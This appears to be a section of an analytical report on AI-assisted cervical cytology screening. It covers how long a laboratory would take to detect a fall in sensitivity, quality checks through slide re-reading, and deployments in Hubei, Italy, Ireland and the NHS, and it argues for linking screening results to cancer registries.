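After a change of scanner or software, the laboratory can rerun its panel of known slides and compare the new galleries with the old ones. Hologic's own scanners agreed on 96% of pairs, so agreement on fewer than about 92 of 100 slides would be unlikely to be due to chance. Old slides can't be used to test a new stain because they still carry the old one, so the laboratory has to make fresh slides from leftover samples and stain half with the old stain and half with the new one.

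### How long a loss of sensitivity can go unnoticed

Suppose sensitivity for HSIL falls from 80% to 70%. The laboratory will then report 12.5% fewer cases. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from ordinary variation, it needs a period in which it would normally report about 500 cases:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.125}\right)^2\approx 500$$

The table shows how long this takes at the four US study laboratories, assuming they normally report HSIL on 0.3% of slides, about the rate in Dallas.

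| Slides a year | HSIL reports a year | Time to detect a fall to 70% | Time to detect a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 14 | 37 years | 9 years |
| 48,000 | 144 | 3.5 years | 10 months |
| 239,750 | 719 | 8 months | 2 months |
| 329,500 | 989 | 6 months | 6 weeks |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the laboratory knows its usual rate exactly and that nothing else changes. In practice, HPV vaccination is lowering the rate of HSIL, so a laboratory could mistake that decline for a loss of sensitivity, or attribute a real loss of sensitivity to vaccination. HPV-first screening doesn't shorten the wait much, because a larger share of the slides show disease but the laboratory reads fewer of them.

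Re-reading a random sample of negative slides hardly helps to detect the fall in sensitivity. At the laboratory with 48,000 slides, that fall would raise the number of missed HSIL slides from 36 to 54 a year. A 10% sample would include about four of the 36 or five of the 54. If the second reader recognised 80% of those, the number found each year would rise from about three to about four, a change too small to notice.

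In another comment to the advisory committee, Gill (2012) argues that second readings are probably less sensitive than first ones. Gill cites a laboratory that re-read 200,000 slides in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytologists. This may reflect poor checking more than excellent screening.

A laboratory with HPV results can use them to better choose which slides to re-read. If a tenth of the women have HPV and account for 90% of the missed lesions, re-reading all their negative slides takes about as much work as re-reading a 10% random sample. The expected yearly count would then rise from 26 to 39, enough to suggest a problem within a year. In the United States, laboratories would have to do this in addition to re-reading the legally required sample. Small laboratories could also pool their figures if they use the same software version and report results by site, so that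 the total does not hide a problem at one of them.

### Hubei

The largest deployment is in Hubei, where the provincial government planned to screen 12.67 million women in three years. *Performance of a Full-Coverage Cervical Cancer Screening Program* covers the first 1.7 million and reports that the system peaked at 35,000 slides a day and was 87.5 times as efficient as manual reading. The second figure is the peak divided by the 400 slides that the system's four pathologists could read by hand in a day. It does not account for the technicians who review the software's results before the pathologists see any slides.

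The actual pace was much slower than the peak. The programme screened 1.54 million women in the five months after its official launch in September 2022, partly during a COVID-19 outbreak. At that rate, screening 12.67 million would take about 41 months, slightly longer than planned. This is still impressive for a province short of pathologists, and two-thirds of the women lived in rural areas.

At peak throughput, the pathologists may not have had enough time to check slides carefully. They were supposed to check every suspicious slide and a random 10% of the negative ones. On a day with 35,000 slides, they would have had to check at least 5,300, or about one every 22 seconds per person if four people shared the work over eight hours. The study does not report how long they spent on each slide.

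For outside quality control, pathologists from other hospitals re-examined 170 cytology slides and 50 biopsies. They confirmed 99% of the positive slides, counting a difference of up to two grades as agreement. They also confirmed all the negative slides, but even if all 170 had been negative, as many as 2% of the programme's negative results could have been wrong.

At CN¥49 per woman, the cost was about CN¥43,000 (US$6,300) for each recorded case of CIN2+. The true cost per case is probably lower, because fewer than one in five women with abnormal cytology had a biopsy on record. Many women went to larger city hospitals for further care, and their results did not reach the programme's database.

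*AI-Powered Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Safeguards Women's Health* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news service Xinhua Silk Road, reports a peak of 50,000 slides a day and says the technology has reached 12 countries and more than 13 million women. It describes tests of 100 samples in Pakistan and about 700 slides in Brazil. In one of the Brazilian tests, the software raised the share of positive slides by 5.9 percentage points, but the article does not say whether biopsies confirmed the extra cases.

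### European laboratories and the NHS

The hospital in Rovereto, Italy, has introduced a system that shows a gallery of 30 images. Dazebaonews' *Tumore del collo dell'utero* (2026) reports that laboratories in the surrounding province test about 40,000 samples a year, counting both HPV tests and cytology. The hospital hopes the system will ease a shortage of cytologists but has not yet measured its local performance. Ireland's national laboratory was still at the feasibility stage in May 2026. Wright writes that the laboratory's study will also assess whether staff find the system comfortable enough for daily use, which matters because readers in MAVARIC found machine-assisted work monotonous.

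Digital cervical cytology does not yet have national approval for routine use in the NHS. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Digital pathology to improve cancer screening and save lives* announced wider use of digital images of tissue samples in cancer screening. The IBMS confirms that the UK National Screening Committee's recommendation does not extend to cervical cytology, which the committee is now reviewing separately. Advisers to the committee want a proposed evaluation in North Bristol to test non-inferiority as well as efficiency. Scotland has approved digital cytology in principle, on condition that a validation study shows non-inferiority.

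Staff shortages are creating pressure to adopt AI screening faster. A 2024 survey found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology posts in Great Britain, and retirements could double the vacancy rate within five years. In England, 89% of women received their results within 14 days in 2023–24, against a target of 98%. The IBMS argues that the evidence now justifies controlled use with independent evaluation. This is reasonable if laboratories keep their microscopes and measure referrals and biopsy results as well as time. They will need the microscopes because local estimates suggest that up to 4% of slides may be unsuitable for digital review.

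| Place | Measured or estimated so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hubei | Coverage, throughput, cost, some biopsies | Missed disease and later cancers |
| Dallas | Reading time and cytology results before live use | Biopsy results and performance in live use |
| Rovereto | No local results reported | Accuracy and time saved |
| Ireland | Feasibility study under way | Whether accuracy matches the microscope |
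| NHS | Staff time, from a model | Accuracy, referrals and total cost in routine use |

### Counting later cancers

Faster reading could prevent cancers if it lets a programme screen more women, but more cancers could develop if the software misses disease that cytologists would have found. Throughput and cost figures can't show which effect is larger. To find out, a programme has to link its results to a cancer registry and count cancers among women with negative slides.

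A single laboratory reads far too few slides to detect a modest rise in cancers among women with negative results. If one in 10,000 of these women later developed cancer, a laboratory reading 48,000 slides a year would need about 26 years to detect a 25% increase. At the same rate, about 160 of the first 1.6 million women with normal results in Hubei would develop cancer, which is enough to detect such an increase. A registry would also capture women treated in the city hospitals. The programme recalls women every three years, so those screened in 2022 were due again in 2025. Researchers could now compare their cancer rates with those of similar women whose slides cytologists read by hand.
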